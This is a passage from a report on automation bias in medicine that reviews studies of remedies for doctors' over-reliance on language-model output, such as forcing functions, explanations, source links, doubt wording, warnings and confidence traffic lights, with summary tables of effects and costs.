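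They would also test the reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output. A hospital could put a false allergy entry into an occasional summary and count how many doctors notice, with software correcting the entry before anyone can act on it. Missed errors would be a reason to reduce the workload or change the procedure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate staff. Doctors who knew that their scores counted might also look for planted allergies and pay less attention to the rest of the summary.

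## What reduces over-reliance

A hospital can also change what its doctors see, when they see it, and what training they get. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, and most have drawbacks. Checking output takes time, and people who become warier of wrong output also reject more correct output.

When an AI is usually right, a small rise in the share of right answers people reject can outweigh a larger drop in the share of wrong answers they accept. A good remedy therefore has to help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones, and few do. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with advice from a language model. Bo's team tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All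 three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts people when they are about to accept an answer quickly. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. The idea is that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead follow their general view of how good the system is, unless something makes them stop.

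Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

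| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy, because people also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

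The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that lets its doctors vote on a design may choose the one that encourages the most over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, but made no significant difference among the rest.

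People who decide before seeing an AI's suggestion can become anchored to their own answer. The kidney specialists who diagnosed cases before seeing GPT-5's suggestions left more than half of their mistakes uncorrected when GPT-5 had the right answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterward. Requiring doctors to commit first may therefore reduce over-reliance but also lose much of the tool's benefit.

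The method also suits a diagnosis better than a long text. A doctor can write down a diagnosis in a few seconds, but she can't write her own summary of a record without doing the work the tool was meant to save. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, therefore designed forcing functions for people who write with AI, including one that has them read first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and lower performance. For summaries, a lighter version might only ask the doctor to check the allergy list before the summary appears.

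### Giving reasons

An explanation could help a reader notice bad reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. The study gave 308 people yes-or-no questions about little-known facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI system. Each person saw right and wrong answers with an explanation, with sources, with both and with neither.

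| Format | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Time spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

People agreed more with an answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Without explanations, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. People who saw an explanation were also more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

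Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

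Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. This reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are hard work to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but didn't reduce over-reliance, because following them took too much effort. In the clearest design, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people used that version.

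This explains much of the disagreement between studies. A fluent paragraph about Brazil gives the reader more to believe but doesn't make the claim much easier to check. A summary that links "No known allergies" to the allergy page of the record is more like the highlighted path in the maze, because the doctor can quickly see the contradiction. But the maze explanations always exposed the AI's mistake, and a language model's explanations often won't, because a model that has misread the record may give reasons that fit its misreading.

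The radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues is the most favorable evidence for explanations from a language model. In the trial, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed | GPT-4's own accuracy |
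|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 75% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 65% for the first on the list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% | 80% |

The 12.2-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2, so step-by-step output very probably helped compared with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize the model's errors. The figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, so lower over-reliance doesn't explain why they outperformed the latter group.

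Part of the advantage probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The radiologists' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded cases where the AI's help made a larger difference. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

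The list did badly even though doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. If so, hospitals should be wary of assuming that more options make doctors more open-minded.

Explanations may be riskier for people who can't judge them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

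### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources did better than explanations in the experiment with little-known facts. When answers had no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and slightly raised agreement with right ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers. When answers included an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong ones by only about 6 points, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

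Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, though people who click may also be more careful in general. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so anyone who looked could find where they contradicted the AI. People can't check an answer against invented or irrelevant citations, and some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

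The best format also depends on how accurate the AI is. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, which favored skepticism. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the table implies they would answer about 69% of questions correctly with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Sources alone would no longer be better than an explanation alone, because people would reject too many right answers.

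Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that most South Americans live in Brazil but gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of formats, because the contradictions arose by chance and appeared in only three of the 12 questions. Software could point out contradictions when they occur.

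Users can look for contradictions themselves by asking the model again, but this seems to help only a little. In a preliminary study, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 16 people examples of follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 tasks, each time from wrong to right.

### Expressing doubt

People rely on a model's answers much more when it sounds sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began with "I would answer it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". Wording can therefore prevent over-reliance if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

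In an experiment with medical questions, people benefited when an AI system expressed doubt, even though the doubt was unrelated to whether its answers were right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI system that was right on half the questions. For some people, the researchers began half of these answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

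| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI that sometimes said "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI, mostly using web search | – | 74.2% |

Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems", had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. The personal wording also made people less willing to use the system, and they did no better with it than people who had no AI.

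Expressing doubt helped partly because the AI was often wrong. Among people who saw the personal wording, accuracy was 8.4 points higher on questions the AI got wrong when it expressed doubt, and 3.0 points lower on questions it got right. At those rates, doubt expressed at random would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, so a more accurate model has to express doubt selectively. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

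### General warnings

A general warning, the same for every answer, is the easiest way to express doubt. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one with 186 medical students. In each of three ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read an argument, presented as ChatGPT's, for the one they had not chosen. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

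The title overstates the evidence. These students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so there was little deference for a warning to reduce. The margin of error also includes a halving or a doubling of the rate. Because the cases fitted both diagnoses, changing one's mind was not clearly a mistake. The trial shows that a warning did little for students who were already skeptical, but it leaves open what a warning would do for a doctor who trusts the tool too much.

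Other evidence also suggests that general warnings may not help much. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which people learned in advance that AI can be an unreliable source. They trusted AI less afterward, but its specific false claims influenced them as much as before.

### Pointing at the risky case

Describing where an AI system tends to fail can help people decide which of its outputs to check. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A hospital could tell a doctor with 30 AI summaries to read, for example, that the summaries often miss allergies recorded only in old letters.

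Software can also rate each answer separately. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomized trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models.

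Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be small. In the earlier trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials were comparable, a gain of 7.6 points could undo about half of that harm. Everyone in the treated group saw both the accuracy rate and the light, so the trial can't show which one helped. The score also covers the evidence doctors gave and the next steps they proposed, so it only indirectly measures how many errors they accepted.

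### When the rating is wrong

A rating can make doctors more careful with some errors and less careful with others. Suppose doctors catch 35% of wrong recommendations without a rating. With a traffic-light rating, they might catch 60% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest, because not seeing a red light reassures them.

| Errors marked red | Caught among those marked red | Caught among the others | Total caught |
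|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| 50 of 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 of 100 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

In this example, the light does more harm than good if it marks fewer than about 38 of the 100 errors. Even the best light in the table makes doctors worse at catching the 20 errors it misses. A false alarm may also lead a doctor to reject a correct recommendation.

The rules for the colors affect both risks. According to the trial's registration, a light was to be green only if the average confidence was 100%, red if it fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, and orange otherwise. The strict rule for green limits false reassurance, but the rule for red depends on the models reporting low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the models gave a wrong recommendation 90% confidence on average, the light would be orange rather than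 red.

The three rating models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the registration. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company and generation as the model that wrote the recommendations, so it may detect an error that a researcher inserted but miss one it would have made itself. The other two may make some of the same mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The light could therefore work less well on a model's own errors than on planted ones.

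A doctor who checks a case only because the light is red does defer somewhat to a second machine, since she lets the raters choose which cases she checks. This is reasonable if the raters find errors better than she could by choosing cases herself. To measure the danger, researchers could show some doctors wrong recommendations with a green light and others the same recommendations with no light. If the first group accepted more of them, the light itself would have caused automation bias.

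If three models rate a recommendation as very doubtful, a hospital's software could hold it back and request a new one instead of showing the doctor a warning light. Showing her the warning makes most sense when she can get information the models lack, for example by examining the patient.

### Training and accountability

Training, which aims to change the user rather than the interface, reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission in Skitka's experiment with pairs. There is less evidence for language models. In one trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training remains limited.

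Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which intervening while doctors were making a decision worked better than teaching them about bias beforehand. This finding fits the traffic-light trial, where the cues made a difference among doctors who had already been trained. It also fits the idea that people know AI makes mistakes but don't think of it while they are busy.

A course is probably more useful if it teaches the weak points of a particular system, since Cabrera's results suggest that knowing them helps a doctor choose what to check. A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives no such help. Practice with immediate feedback is also promising, since the people who discussed reasoning questions with chatbots learned which chatbots to trust only when someone told them the right answers. A hospital could use old records for this practice, so that no patient is at risk. The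 main drawback is the time training takes. Twenty hours of training for 500 doctors takes 10,000 working hours, and the hospital may have to repeat part of it when it changes models.

Accountability gives people a reason to check. In another flight-simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students whom they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Payment can also help. People in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Neither result shows what accountability does in a hospital, where a doctor may have no time to check. Accountability could also make her rely on the tool too little, since ignoring it is her safest course if she expects blame for accepting a wrong summary but none for ignoring a right one.

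### Comparing the remedies

The effects below come from different tasks and measures, so a larger number doesn't always mean a better remedy. The evidence ratings concern people using language models, so results from studies with mazes or flight simulators count for less.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking to see advice | Wrong suggestions followed fell from 64% to 48%; no gain in overall accuracy | Extra time and complexity; less use of right suggestions | Moderate for simple decisions, weak for long texts |
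| Ordinary explanations | Agreement with wrong answers rose from 78% to 83% | More over-reliance, though also more use of right answers | Moderate |
| Explanations that make errors easy to see | Wrong suggestions followed fell to zero in the clearest maze design | Designers need a way to expose the error | Good for mazes, weak for language models |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists' accuracy 12.2 points higher than without AI | More to read; no clear drop in over-reliance compared with little or no explanation | Moderate for accuracy, weak for over-reliance |
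| Links to sources | Agreement with wrong answers fell by 10 points without an explanation and 6 with one | About 20 to 30 seconds more per wrong answer; most people never click | Moderate if the sources are accurate |
| "I'm not sure" wording | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% with an AI that was right half the time | Less willingness to use the system; lower accuracy if a good model expresses doubt at random | Moderate |
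| General warning | No clear change (15.9% changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.3%) | Almost none | Weak, because the students already discounted the advice |
| Accuracy rate and traffic light | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9) | Running three rating models; false reassurance when they are wrong | Promising, but only one trial of 72 doctors |
| Training | Fewer wrong directives followed in a flight simulator; no change in missed events | Hours of staff time | Weak |
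| Accountability | Less automation bias in a flight simulator | Possible under-reliance | Weak |
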